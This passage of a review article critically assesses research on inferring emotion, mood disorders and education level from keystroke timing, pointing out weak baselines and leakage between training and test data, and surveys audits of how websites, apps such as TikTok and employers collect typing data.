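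The accuracy figures for single emotions overstate how well the model performed. Wampfler and colleagues report 82% accuracy for stress, but participants ticked "stress" in only 16% of reports, so always answering "not stressed" would have been right 84% of the time. For anger, the model was 90% accurate, while always answering "not angry" would have been right 96% of the time. The AUCs, 0.83 for stress and 0.77 for anger, are more informative. They show that the model ranked stressed moments above others fairly well.

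The model also needed earlier typing from each person in this test, though no self-reports, because it compared each new grid with the average of that person's earlier ones. The grid shows which pairs of keys someone used, so the network could pick up some of their vocabulary as well as their timing. Wampfler and colleagues acknowledge that some of the text can be recovered from the grid.

When they fine-tuned the model on a person's own self-reports, the AUC rose by 0.07 for valence, 0.05 for arousal and 0.04 for dominance. Most of the gain came from the first 40 to 60 reports, which would take the average participant 7 to 11 days. The researchers note that some of the gain may be unrelated to typing. If someone nearly always reports feeling good, fine-tuning can simply make the model predict "good" more often. A fair test would therefore compare the personal model with a program that always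 predicts that person's most common answer.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report much weaker results in *EmoPhone*. They collected 53,139 self-reports from 282 students at a Korean university over three annual rounds of about four weeks each. Their models combine many kinds of data from phones and fitness bands, and include keystrokes only in the second and third rounds, so the scores don't measure typing alone. When a model trained on the earlier part of each person's records and predicted the last part, the average AUC for valence, arousal, stress and disturbance was 0.60. It was 0.57 for unseen people in the same round and 0.54 for a different year's round. The AUC for stress fell the most, from 0.627 to 0.554 and then 0.525. The models for the cross-year test used only data available in all three rounds, which excludes keystrokes, so the last drop is not evidence about typing.

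These are the three field studies that tested both kinds of model:

| Study | What the AUC covers | With the person's own labelled data | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Four emotions, typing only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Wampfler and colleagues | Valence, arousal and dominance, typing and movement | 0.85, 0.89, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.84, 0.82 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Average of four ratings, many sensors | 0.60 | 0.57 |

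The drop appears each time, but the differences between studies are far larger. One reason may be that Wampfler and colleagues offered a self-report only after someone had typed at least 80 characters, so every label came with fresh typing. Zhang and colleagues sent 10 to 15 prompts a day, and participants may not have typed anything just before a prompt. The two teams also defined their categories differently. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the study design until someone runs both methods on the same data.

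Models still perform worse on people who were not in their training data, even with newer training methods. Zhang and colleagues tested several techniques meant to help models transfer to new users. The techniques raised a basic neural network's AUC by 0.01 to 0.02, but the resulting networks did not consistently outperform the best conventional models.

More data might help, but the evidence is mixed. Wampfler and colleagues found that performance levelled off once the training set included 60% to 80% of the participants. They also estimated, by extending the trend in a straight line, that doubling the number of participants could raise the AUC for valence from 0.78 to around 0.83. Labelled data is scarce. A model could learn a great deal about how typing varies from the 136 million keystrokes that Dhakal and colleagues collected, but their study did not ask the typists how they felt.

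### Bipolar disorder and depression

Clinical studies track people's mood over weeks, usually with ratings by interviewers or psychiatrists. Several use BiAffect, a phone keyboard from the University of Illinois that records keystroke timing, backspaces, autocorrections and the phone's movement, but not what people write.

Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata*, enrolled 19 people with bipolar disorder for eight weeks. Trained staff interviewed them by phone each week and scored their depression and mania. The analysis covers only the 64 weekly ratings from the nine who provided at least four weeks of typing. Seven measures of typing and phone movement together explained 41% of the variation in depression scores and 34% of the variation in mania scores (on a logarithmic scale). Depression was worse in weeks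 with slower typing, more autocorrections, more typing sessions and more movement of the phone.

A model built from seven measures of nine people can fit a good deal of noise. Adjusting the mania result for the number of measures lowers it from 34% to 26%. Zulueta and colleagues calculated these percentages on the same weeks they had used to build the models, so they don't show how well typing would predict a new patient's mood, or the same patient's mood next month. They had expected people to type in fewer sessions when depressed, but found the opposite. They had also included changes in the daily pattern of typing as a sign of disturbed sleep, but found no link between these changes and either depression or mania.

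A larger BiAffect study found no statistically significant difference in backspace use between people with mood disorders and healthy people. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms*, followed 128 adults, 101 of whom had a mood disorder, for up to four weeks. Backspaces made up 16.5% of key presses in the patients and 14.5% in the healthy group (*P* = .11).

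Liu and colleagues then sorted people into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. The medium group scored 2.3 points higher than the low group on a standard depression scale. The high group did not differ from the low group in depression but had higher mania ratings. However, the high group had only nine people, and the researchers had chosen three groups partly because that division matched the diagnoses well, which makes a link with symptoms easier to find. Zulueta and colleagues found the opposite for mania, with fewer backspaces when it was worse. Both results could be true, since one study tracked ratings from week to week and the other compared different people. But a clinician who saw a patient's backspace rate rise would not know which result to apply.

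The highest reported BiAffect result is 90% accuracy in classifying bipolar depression. Kutcher, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, attribute it to a neural network built by Cao and colleagues. Another review, *Digital Phenotyping in Bipolar Disorder*, reports that the sample was 40 people, half of them healthy, over eight weeks. If the test included people from the training data, the network may have done well partly by recognising them.

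Kutcher and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of bipolar disorder that used phones, wearables and other passive sensors. Of these studies, 34 had 50 or fewer participants, and researchers had rarely checked their models on outside data. In one small BiAffect study in the review, unstable typing speed predicted later depressive symptoms but not mania. Kutcher and colleagues also note that remote monitoring has not yet significantly improved patients' outcomes.

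A larger sample now comes from *Smartphone accelerometer data as a proxy for clinical data*, which draws on 291 people who downloaded BiAffect from Apple's app store, with about three months of data each. However, the paper is mainly about how the phone moves during typing.

Slower typing in people with mood disorders may also reflect slower thinking. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* describes a study in which people who did better on a test of mental flexibility typed faster and more consistently through the day. Participants with mood disorders did worse on that test. A model that detects slower typing may be detecting a cognitive difficulty, which could have causes other than a mood disorder, such as age or a neurological illness.

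### Stress during ordinary work

There is very little evidence from people doing ordinary work. Unni, Gowda and Smeaton (2021), in *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability*, recorded two people on their own laptops during sessions such as writing a paper or answering emails. One contributed 23 hours of typing and the other 2.5 hours. Epp and colleagues had used self-reports, but Unni and colleagues considered these not completely reliable. They had participants wear a fitness band instead and used heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, as a sign of stress.

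Unni and colleagues timed the ten most common letter pairs in English, such as "th" and "he", in overlapping five-minute windows, then compared changes in typing with changes in heart rate variability. They found little correlation for either person. However, only 44% of the first participant's windows contained even one of the ten pairs, and heart rate variability can also fall because of tiredness, dehydration or illness. They concluded that they needed a more detailed measure of typing, probably tailored to each person. They also cite a study that compared people's typing with their sleep scores from the day before and found no significant relationship.

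A profile of Smeaton's team in Research Features nevertheless describes the link between keystroke timing and stress as established, and mentions the heart rate work without giving its result. A study of two people can't settle the question either way. But it gives a company no support for monitoring stress among its office staff, and the participants in the larger field studies were almost all students using phones.

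### Agreement and conflict with the laboratory

Field and laboratory studies agree most clearly that typing differs from person to person. In Lau's study, accuracy fell from 89.5% with personal models to 59% on people not in the training data, a much larger drop than in any of the field studies. The fixed order of Lau's two rounds probably helped the personal models. Personal models get less of this help in everyday life, where good and bad moments come in no fixed order.

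Wampfler and colleagues had earlier run a laboratory study, *Affective State Prediction Based on Semi-Supervised Learning from Smartphone Touch Data*, in which 70 people held text conversations designed to provoke different feelings. Performance did not drop sharply in the field. Compared with the laboratory study, the AUC was 0.04 higher for arousal and 0.02 higher for dominance, but 0.05 lower for valence and 0.07 lower for both anger and happiness. The team had also changed its model and cut the typing sample from three minutes to about 30 seconds, so the setting is only one possible cause of these differences.

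The results conflict most over stress. In the laboratory, Silva and colleagues distinguished stressful from easy conditions in unseen people with 65% accuracy from timing alone. In the field, stress was the emotion that Mandi and colleagues' timing models recognised worst, and the performance of Zhang and colleagues' models fell most for stress when they were tested on new people. People may use the word for a wider range of experiences in everyday life. A laboratory stressor is meant to be unpleasant, but in the self-reports collected by Wampfler and colleagues, people were also happy in about a third of their stressed moments. A busy afternoon that is going well and a dispute with a manager may both be labelled "stressed" but affect typing differently.

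### How many warnings would be false

As with the laboratory model of Silva and colleagues, false warnings could far outnumber correct ones in a workplace. Take an illustrative company in which 100 of 1,000 workers are distressed and a detector is right 75% of the time for distressed and other workers alike. It flags 75 distressed workers and 225 others, so three flags in four are wrong, and it misses 25 people who are distressed. In general, if a share *p* of workers is distressed and the detector is right with probability *a* in both groups, the share of flags that are correct is

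*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

If only 20 of the 1,000 workers were distressed, the same detector would flag 15 of them and 245 others, so 94% of its flags would be wrong.

The 75% is generous for this research. If a model's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that is right 75% of the time in both groups has an AUC of about 0.83. That matches the best field result for stress, which Wampfler and colleagues obtained by combining typing with phone movement. On the same assumption, a detector with the AUC of 0.57 that Zhang and colleagues found for unseen people would be right about 55% of the time. It would flag 55 distressed workers and 405 others. Only 12% of the workers it flagged would be distressed, compared with 10% of workers picked at random.

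Checking repeatedly might not help. If the detector's mistakes were independent from week to week, four weekly checks would wrongly flag, at least once, 68% of the workers who were not distressed, but the company could reduce false alarms by acting only on repeated flags. However, the general version of TapSense did consistently badly on particular people, which suggests that mistakes depend partly on how a person types. Someone whose normal typing resembles other people's distressed typing would be flagged week after week, and the company could mistake the repeated flags for confirmation that the person was distressed.

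## Studies that predict education level from typing

There is much less research on predicting education level from typing than on inferring emotion. Four papers report success, and Tsimperidis is an author of all four. Those that give a figure report accuracies of around 84% to 87%, far above what always guessing the most common education level would achieve. However, the main study probably tested its model on people whose typing was also in its training data, and no independent team seems to have repeated the result.

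### The R2BN study

Tsimperidis and colleagues hoped that education level could serve as circumstantial evidence in criminal investigations, where investigators may know which computer sent a message but not who typed it. A saved email doesn't contain key timings, so the method would help only if a program had recorded them as the message was typed. The researchers suggest building the method into email and messaging software. They also mention targeted advertising as a possible use.

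They recorded volunteers' everyday typing over ten months, using a logging program for Windows computers. Volunteers gave their education level on ISCED, a UNESCO scale that makes qualifications from different countries comparable. The 242 logs were spread unevenly across five categories:

| Education level | Logs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary | 40 | 16.5% |
| Post-secondary, below higher education | 15 | 6.2% |
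| Short higher-education course | 43 | 17.8% |
| Bachelor's or equivalent | 85 | 35.1% |
| Master's or doctorate | 59 | 24.4% |

The model's input was the list of 162 average timings described earlier. The researchers chose the keys and key pairs based on how often people used them. This was sound, because choosing the timings that differed most between education levels could have let the test data influence the model.

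R2BN improves on a single radial basis function network by training a series of them, a technique called boosting. After each round, it gives more weight to the logs that the latest network got wrong, so the next network concentrates on them. In the two-category version that the paper sets out, a network with error rate *ε* gets a vote of

*A* = ½ ln((1 − *ε*)/*ε*).

The method then multiplies the weight of each misclassified log by e^*A* and the weight of every other log by e^−*A*. If a network gets 20% of the logs wrong, *A* is about 0.69, so their weights double and the other weights halve. The misclassified 20% make up half the total weight in the next round. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the networks.

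With 55 rounds, R2BN classified 86.8% of the logs correctly. A single network classified 79.3% correctly, and eight other standard methods scored between 55% and 71%. The researchers tried various numbers of rounds and reported the best result, but this can't have raised the accuracy much, since every setting from ten rounds upwards scored at least 84%.

They also merged the lower levels to make the categories more even in size. Accuracy was 87.2% with four categories and 88.4% with three. The paper reports these results as more than 62 and 54 points above the baseline, which is apparently random guessing. They are 52 and 48 points above the majority baseline, which is still a large improvement.

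### The Bulgarian study

In *Finding the Age and Education Level of Bulgarian-Speaking Internet Users*, Grunova and Tsimperidis (2023) tried a simpler version of the task. They approached hundreds of people, and several dozen agreed to take part. The researchers collected 46 logs of about 3,500 keystrokes each between March and May 2022. Volunteers could type in any program and turn the recording on and off.

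The researchers used only the average dwell time for each key to predict whether people had a university education. Two of their four models, a neural network and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), each correctly classified 40 of the 46 logs (86.96%). Naive Bayes was the least accurate, at 60.87%.

Grunova and Tsimperidis describe their accuracy as similar to R2BN's, but 87% is a weaker result with two categories than with five. One of two categories must contain at least half the logs, so always guessing the larger one gives at least 50% accuracy.

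| Study | Logs | Categories | Majority baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimperidis and colleagues | 242 | 5 | 35.1% | 86.8% |
| Same logs, regrouped | 242 | 4 | 35.1% | 87.2% |
| Same logs, regrouped | 242 | 3 | 40.5% | 88.4% |
| Grunova and Tsimperidis | 46 | 2 | At least 50% | 87.0% |

The sample is also very small. Even if each log came from a different person, the 95% confidence interval around 40 out of 46 would run from about 74% to 94%. That range doesn't account for the researchers trying many model settings to find the highest accuracy. With so few logs, a setting can come out best just because it got two or three borderline cases right by luck.

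### The same people in training and test data

R2BN is meant for use on strangers, so it needs to pass a test on people whose typing was not in its training data. Tsimperidis and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. But they describe dividing the dataset rather than the volunteers, and mention no step to keep all of one person's logs in the same part.

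The R2BN paper doesn't give the number of volunteers, but a later paper makes an estimate possible. *User attribution through keystroke dynamics-based author age estimation*, by Tsimperidis, Rostami and colleagues, used 387 logs from 118 people. Of these, 43 joined in a second phase of recording, so the other 75 must have produced the 239 logs from the first phase. The 242 logs in the R2BN paper are probably largely those first-phase recordings, which would mean about three logs per person.

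If researchers randomly assign a person's three logs to ten parts, the chance that all three land in the same part is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the model trains on at least one log from a person it is later tested on. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training.

An invented example shows how much leakage could matter. Suppose 80 people contribute three logs each, 240 in all, and typing has no connection with education. A model recognises the typist in 80% of the test logs because it has trained on another log from the same person, and it returns that person's education level. For the remaining logs, it guesses the most common level, which is right 35% of the time. It gets 192 logs right by recognition and about 17 by guessing, for a total of 209 out of 240, or 87%. On people it had never seen, the same model would score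 35%. In general, if the model recognises a share *r* of the logs and the majority baseline is *b*, its accuracy is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

An accuracy like R2BN's could therefore arise without any link between typing and education, though this doesn't show that it did. The model would have to match about four in five logs to the right person, which is plausible with thousands of keystrokes per log. Plank (2018), in *Predicting Authorship and Author Traits from Keystroke Dynamics*, found that typing features identified authors much better than the text did. For predicting age and gender, combining typing with text worked best. Plank concluded that typing conveys identity better than text does, but that text discloses more about traits.

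The models that did well also fit this explanation. A radial basis function network compares a new log with stored clusters of similar logs, so another log by the same person can improve its prediction. In the age study, this type of network reached 89.7%, while the best results of four other methods ranged from 68% to 76%. Its best settings used 110 to 130 clusters, about as many as there were people. The similar numbers may be a coincidence, and a complex but real relationship between age and typing would also favour a flexible model.

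Leakage is less of a concern in the Bulgarian study if most of the several dozen participants supplied just one log. Grunova and Tsimperidis don't name the method they used to validate their models, so readers can't check for leakage. Their result may be the better evidence on this point, despite the much smaller sample.

A study of gender is a more obvious case. Maulina and Charisma (2025), in *Gender Classification Using Keystroke Dynamics*, used IKDD, a public dataset that Tsimperidis and others released in 2024. It has 533 logs from 164 people. Maulina and Charisma turned the logs into 276,782 rows, or about 1,700 per person. They then removed the user numbers, partly to prevent leakage, and split the data 80:20 between training and testing.

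Removing the user numbers made it impossible to keep each person's rows together. Each row also listed the person's age group, education level, handedness, native language and device. In a sample of 164 people, a combination of these details may identify one person, whose gender the model could have learned from the training rows. Accuracy was 95% with all the features, compared with 81.2% in the original IKDD paper, but neither result shows how well the model would work for someone who wasn't in its training data.

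For gender and age, there are now results from unseen people. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, took models trained to verify typists' identity and examined their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which such a model represents a person. They trained simple classifiers to predict gender from the embeddings and applied them to people outside the training data. The baseline in this table is the share of the larger gender in each dataset:

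| Dataset | Men and women | Majority baseline | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETA (touchscreens) | 231 and 185 | 56% | 61–63% |
| KeyRecs | 60 and 39 | 61% | 67–69% |
| IKDD | 88 and 76 | 54% | 67% |

The baselines are approximate because the test group may have had a different balance of men and women. Accuracy for age on IKDD was about 61%. Khan and colleagues used embeddings rather than the original timings, so the gap between their 67% for gender and the 81.2% in the IKDD paper doesn't directly measure leakage. But their results suggest that typing carries a modest amount of information about people who weren't in the training data. Khan and colleagues didn't test education level, although IKDD includes it.

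### What else the model could be detecting

Even a model that passed an unseen-person test might be detecting something correlated with education, such as age. In a hypothetical sample, 40 of 50 younger people and 15 of 50 older people have degrees. A model that could only distinguish young from old might predict a degree for every younger person and no degree for every older one. It would be right about 40 younger people and 35 older ones, for an accuracy of 75%, compared with 55% for predicting a degree for everyone. But it couldn't distinguish graduates from non-graduates of the same age.

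The Bulgarian study gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Its best model for age used the same 46 logs and distinguished people aged up to 45 from older people with 93.5% accuracy, compared with a majority baseline of 54%. That accuracy was higher than any of the results for education.

Age results also have confounders. In the age study by Tsimperidis and colleagues, people aged 18 to 25 or over 45 produced 20% of the logs in the first phase but 64% of those added in the second. If volunteers in the later phase had newer computers, a model could have used differences between keyboards as a clue to age. The researchers also seem to have ranked the timings by how well they separated the age groups before dividing the data for testing, so information from the test data may have leaked into the model.

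Native language affects typing too. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports an experiment with 492 people whose native language was English, French, German, Spanish or Italian. The experiment measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Balanced accuracy was 71% for telling native English speakers from the rest, where guessing would give 50%, and 45% for identifying which of the five languages was native, where guessing would give 20%. If graduates in a sample were more likely than non-graduates to have a particular native language, a model could predict education by detecting that language.

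The other CREST experiment tested whether people type the letter pairs in their own names unusually fast. Using flight times from 84 people, the researchers predicted with a balanced accuracy of about 70% which pairs occurred in an anonymous person's name. Familiarity with particular letter sequences therefore affects typing rhythm. Someone's job could also affect it, since a lawyer and a nurse type different words every day.

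The R2BN data may contain clues to occupation other than typing rhythm. A programmer would use brackets and other symbols far more than most people. Rarely used keys have no timing in the list, so the pattern of missing values could show what kind of text someone had been writing. The model might have used that pattern, depending on how the software treated missing values.

Computer experience is harder to classify as a confounder, because education most plausibly affects typing through practice. But a model that detects practice would make most of its errors on people whose work doesn't match what others expect from their education.

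The keyboard may also affect predictions. Volunteers who use the same laptop throughout a study are easier for the model to recognise, because the hardware affects their typing data in a consistent way. The type of keyboard could also help the model predict the education level of people it has not seen before if, for example, students tend to use laptops and office workers tend to use separate keyboards. Maulina and Charisma describe the effect of different devices as a significant unsolved problem in this research.

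### Replication since 2018

Tsimperidis and colleagues published the R2BN paper online in September 2018 and in print in February 2020. The later education results all come from him and his co-authors. *The Keyboard Knows About You* (Tsimperidis and Arampatzis, 2020) reports high accuracy for education level, gender, age and handedness, using 118 volunteers. The age study also had 118 people, so the recordings are probably the same. *Classifying Users Through Keystroke Dynamics* (Tsimperidis, Peikos and Arampatzis, 2021) reports 84.3% accuracy for education level with 110 volunteers, who may well come from the same group.

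The Bulgarian study extends the work to another language and alphabet, but its new data come from only a few dozen people. Shadman and colleagues include education level in their survey of the field but cite only the R2BN study as evidence for it.

Recent work on phones has concentrated on other traits. Roy, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive contrivance for recognising traits in keystroke dynamics*, recruited smartphone users with varied levels of education but predicted their age group, gender, handedness and whether they typed with one hand or two. *Unlocking Personal Characteristics*, a thesis on mobile devices, covers name, age, gender and handedness. Neither tests predictions of education level on a touchscreen, where people type with their thumbs and autocorrect changes what they need to type.

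Larger samples may also lower accuracy. The age study cites work by Pentel that used more than 7,000 recordings and reached 61.6% accuracy across six age groups. That task was harder because it had more categories and only about 320 keystrokes per recording, so sample size probably doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried to predict education level on a similar scale.

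### Better tests of the education result

Researchers could already use IKDD to measure how much a model's accuracy depends on having the same people in the training and test data. They could run the same model twice, first dividing the data by log and then by person, and compare the accuracy. They could also shuffle the education levels among the volunteers, giving all of one person's logs the same false label. If the model still scored well when they divided the data by log, it would have to be recognising people, because the labels would no longer reflect education.

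It is not unusual to require that training and test data come from different people. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026), for example, is described in its subtitle as a subject-disjoint study, meaning one that separates people in this way.

A good test would also need many more people. With 75 people and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, however many logs each person supplies. With 1,000 people, it is about three points. The test would need enough people at each education level, too. R2BN's smallest category has 15 logs, which would come from only five people if each supplied three.

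Researchers could reduce confounding by comparing people of similar age, native language and occupation who used the same type of keyboard. They could also train a model to predict education from those details alone, then test whether adding typing data improved its predictions for new people. If it didn't, a company that already knew those details about someone would learn nothing more about their education from their typing.

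According to Inputlog's *Building a library*, the public KLiCKe corpus contains keystroke logs of essays written in 2022 by people recruited online, along with the writers' age, gender, native language and education level. It also includes measures of their typing skill and vocabulary, so researchers could check whether any link between typing patterns and education remains after accounting for both. A model that passed this test would then need to work, without further adjustment, on a second group of people recorded by a different team on other keyboards.

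## How typing data is collected without the typist noticing

The studies described so far recorded the typing of volunteers. Websites, apps and employers can collect much the same data without asking, because any program that receives a key press can also note the time. Audits have shown that some companies record what people type. But a company that records keystrokes may never analyse their rhythm, or may do so only to check who is typing. Evidence that companies record typing therefore doesn't show that anyone is using it to infer emotion or education level.

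### Access to keystrokes without a permission prompt

A website needs the user's permission to turn on the camera or read the device's location. It doesn't need permission to respond to key presses, because ordinary features such as search suggestions and keyboard shortcuts depend on them. The page's code registers an event listener, a function that the browser runs whenever a key goes down or comes up. The browser passes the function the name of the key, and the function can record the time of each event and send the results to a server.

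Many websites include code from other companies, for example to count visitors or show advertisements. Code loaded directly into a page can usually register listeners for key events just as the site's own code can. Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Every Keystroke You Make*, found that outside companies' code had registered 81.3% of the event listeners on the sites they tested, although the most common listeners were for events such as page loading and scrolling. The surrounding page's code normally cannot access a field inside a frame from a different web address, such as a payment form run by a bank.

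A phone app receives the text that people type into its own fields and can note when the text changes. With the phone's standard keyboard, the app usually gets no signal when the finger lifts, so it can measure the intervals between characters more easily than dwell time (how long each key is held). The keyboard is a program that receives the taps in almost every app, which is how research keyboards such as TapSense and BiAffect recorded everyday typing. Phones generally warn people who switch to another company's keyboard that it may collect what they type, but there is no separate permission for timing.

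On a work computer, the employer decides which programs run and what they may access. Monitoring software can receive keystrokes from the operating system no matter which program the employee is typing in, without showing anything on the screen.

### Audits of websites

Munir and colleagues tested 15,000 of the million most popular sites, visiting 125,355 pages. Their automated browser filled in forms without submitting them and also pressed keys outside any text field. They then checked whether an outside company's script had registered for key events and whether the typed text went to a server that didn't belong to the site.

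Outside scripts had registered for key events on 38.52% of the sites, but Munir and colleagues caught them sending typed text elsewhere on only 3.18%. Most of the text came from general form fields (2.09% of sites) or was an email address (1.09%). The gap between registering and sending was wide for some companies and narrow for others:

| Source of the script | Sites where it registered for key events | Sites where it sent typed data |
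|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's analytics | 8.49% | 0.10% |
| DoubleVerify | 5.55% | 0.04% |
| Yandex | 1.75% | 0.80% |
| Google | 1.35% | 0.60% |
| FullStory | 0.59% | 0.10% |

A script may register for key events only to respond to shortcuts or to measure how fast the page reacts, so the 38.52% measures the opportunity to collect typing data rather than actual collection. Sending typed text can also have an obvious purpose. Google's script was active only in a search box that Google supplied to other sites, and it used the text to suggest searches. Yandex's script ran when the test browser pressed keys anywhere on the page, but it sent only what the browser typed into form fields.

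The 3.18% figure is a minimum for the collection of typed text, because the researchers could recognise their text only if a script sent it unaltered or in one of the encodings they checked. It is not an estimate of how many sites collect typing rhythm. The researchers searched the traffic for words and addresses they had typed, so they would have missed a script that sent only dwell and flight times, and some of the scripts they did catch may have sent the text without any timings.

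Scripts can also read the contents of a field without listening for key events. Munir and colleagues found outside companies collecting form entries on 14.5% of the sites, most commonly in this way. Reading a field once gives the text but not the typing rhythm, so it is of little use for keystroke dynamics. A script could reconstruct some of the rhythm by checking the field many times a second, but listening for key events is simpler and more precise.

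An earlier audit, *Leaky Forms* by Senol, Acar and colleagues, focused on email addresses, which advertisers use to recognise the same person on different sites and devices. In May and June 2021 the researchers visited the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Germany and once from New York. Their program typed an address into any email field it found but never submitted the form. Tracking companies still received the address, or a scrambled version of it, on 1,844 sites in the visits from Germany and 2,950 in those from New York.

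Some of the companies received the address one character at a time. In the European test, FullStory did so on 182 sites and an Adobe service on 160. Senol and colleagues attribute this to session replay services, which record visits so that a site's owner can watch how people use its pages. These services probably record typing rhythm too, because playing a visit back at its original speed requires the time of each event. But the audit didn't check whether time stamps were sent with the characters. Even without time stamps, a server could estimate the intervals between keystrokes from when each character arrived, though network delays would make the estimates less accurate. In tests by Munir and colleagues, Yandex's script sent typed text in periodic batches, which would make arrival times even less useful.

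Refusing consent through cookie banners did little to prevent leaks. Among the sites where Senol and colleagues detected a consent dialog, 202 had leaks in the European test when the program ignored the dialog, and 201 had them when it rejected everything. In the American test, the number fell from 228 to 199.

Companies sometimes also recorded sensitive typing by accident, because the filters meant to exclude it failed. Session replay scripts collected passwords on 52 sites, and 50 of these cases involved Yandex. Its code was supposed to skip password fields, but the filter failed on some sites, almost all of them built with React, a popular programming framework. After Senol and colleagues reported the problem, two tracking companies, whose scripts were on a combined five million sites, released fixes.

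Tracing what happens to the data after collection is much harder. Munir and colleagues gave each site a different email address and later received unsolicited marketing through 50 of the sites. They had caught a script sending out typed text on only three of those. Even in these cases they couldn't tell which company had passed the address on, because the messages often came from senders with no visible connection to the site or the script. Typing rhythm would be even harder to trace, because analysing someone's keystroke timings doesn't produce anything like a marketing email to show where the data went.

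### TikTok's in-app browser

Many phone apps open links in their own browser instead of the phone's usual one. The app can then add code to any website it displays, even if the site's owner didn't choose to include it. *Announcing InAppBrowser.com* (Krause, 2022) introduced a web page that lists the commands an app adds when someone opens the page inside that app. Krause used it to test seven iPhone apps, including TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat.

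TikTok's code was set up to detect every key press on outside websites, which could include passwords and card numbers. Instagram's code was set up to detect taps and the selection of text fields, but Krause does not report that it detected key presses. The two events he names for TikTok, keydown and keypress, both occur when a key goes down, so code using only these events could measure the time between presses but not how long each key was held (dwell time).

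Krause says he did not show that TikTok recorded or transmitted anything. TikTok confirmed that the code existed but said the company used it only for debugging, troubleshooting and monitoring performance. It denied collecting keystrokes or text through the code in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *TikTok denies claims of keystroke monitoring with in-app browser*. Zach Edwards, an independent researcher interviewed by Vice, agreed that the code could capture typed text but said that only monitoring the data sent to TikTok's servers could confirm whether it did.

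Other apps could have registered for key presses even if Krause's tool found no sign of it, because since late 2020 Apple has let apps run code in an isolated environment that a web page can't inspect. Krause's tests are also more than four years old, and he now labels the article outdated.

A later audit did examine data leaving the app. TikTok hired the security company NCC Group to compare what its European apps collected with what its privacy policy disclosed. According to NCC Group's *Project Clover Data Collection Assessment Executive Summary* (2025), the policy covered everything the apps collected, either by name or under a broader category. The testers relied on TikTok to decrypt some of the data. The summary doesn't mention keystrokes, and because the policy is broadly worded, the match doesn't show whether the apps collected them.

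### Privacy policies that name typing rhythm

TikTok's *Privacy Policy* (2025) for regions without their own version lists "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical information the company collects automatically, along with file names and battery state. This version, dated 8 July 2025, was still in place on 1 August 2026. TikTok's US policy uses the same phrase, as quoted in *Keystroke Pattern and Clipboard Content Collection*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas captured the wording in March 2026 and last verified it in May. TikTok updated the policy again on 15 July, and the change described in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Privacy Policy* concerns teenagers.

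The policy is better evidence than Krause's tests that TikTok collects typing rhythm, because it is the company's own account of its practices, but it only covers what TikTok may collect. TikTok doesn't define "patterns or rhythms", name the parts of the app where it records them or explain why it collects them in particular. It lists them with device details, which might suggest that it uses them to tell people from automated accounts, but the policy doesn't confirm this.

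*TikTok expands data collection in Europe, the United Kingdom and Switzerland* (Duong, 2025) reports that TikTok also extended its European policy from 30 November 2025 to allow it to collect data from people's interactions with websites in its in-app browser. That wording could cover typing on outside sites, but it could equally cover only which links people open. It doesn't show that TikTok has put the code Krause found to a new use.

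Security Magazine reported in February 2025 that the privacy policy of DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot company, also listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms", and described this as perhaps the most concerning part of the company's data collection. DeepSeek has since revised the policy, so the report is not evidence of what it collects now. DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 10 February, gives IP addresses, device identifiers and cookies as examples of data the company collects automatically, and says that its services are not designed to process sensitive data, including biometric data. Neither statement rules out recording keystrokes, because the examples are not a complete list and a company may not regard typing rhythm as biometric if it doesn't use it to identify anyone.

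Chatbots are a particularly rich source of typing data because people write them long messages in their own words, sometimes about their health or work. But chatbot companies also receive the text, so they need keystroke timings less to infer emotion or education level, unless they want to analyse drafts that users delete before sending.

### Monitoring at work

Several reports say workplace monitoring has grown in 2026. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) attributes the rise to AI and describes many employees as monitored in real time. Hale (2026), in *Now is the time for employers to be open*, reports that employees say more bosses are using tracking software and want them to declare it publicly. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know*, describes employers following workers' locations, timing their tasks and using the cameras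 on company laptops. Because monitoring takes many forms, its overall growth doesn't show how many employers record keystrokes.

A program that stores every key press with a precise time stamp keeps the data a model needs, even if the employer bought it to investigate data theft or count working hours. Dwell and flight times are lost if the program reports only how many keys an employee pressed each hour. An employer that logged its staff's keystrokes to train AI agents to do office work could also collect the timing, even though the training might need only the order of the actions.

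Researchers at Vanderbilt University, Northeastern University and the University of California at Berkeley investigated nine platforms that employers use to monitor workers. They logged 121 instances of the platforms sending worker data to outside companies, including Meta, according to Bussewitz's Associated Press article *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026). Bussewitz also reports that common monitoring programs shared names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it.

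These findings matter for typing data because a worker who knows about the monitoring may still not know who else receives the results. With a name or email address, an outside company could also connect a worker's data with information it already holds about them. The findings don't establish that anyone outside received keystroke timings.

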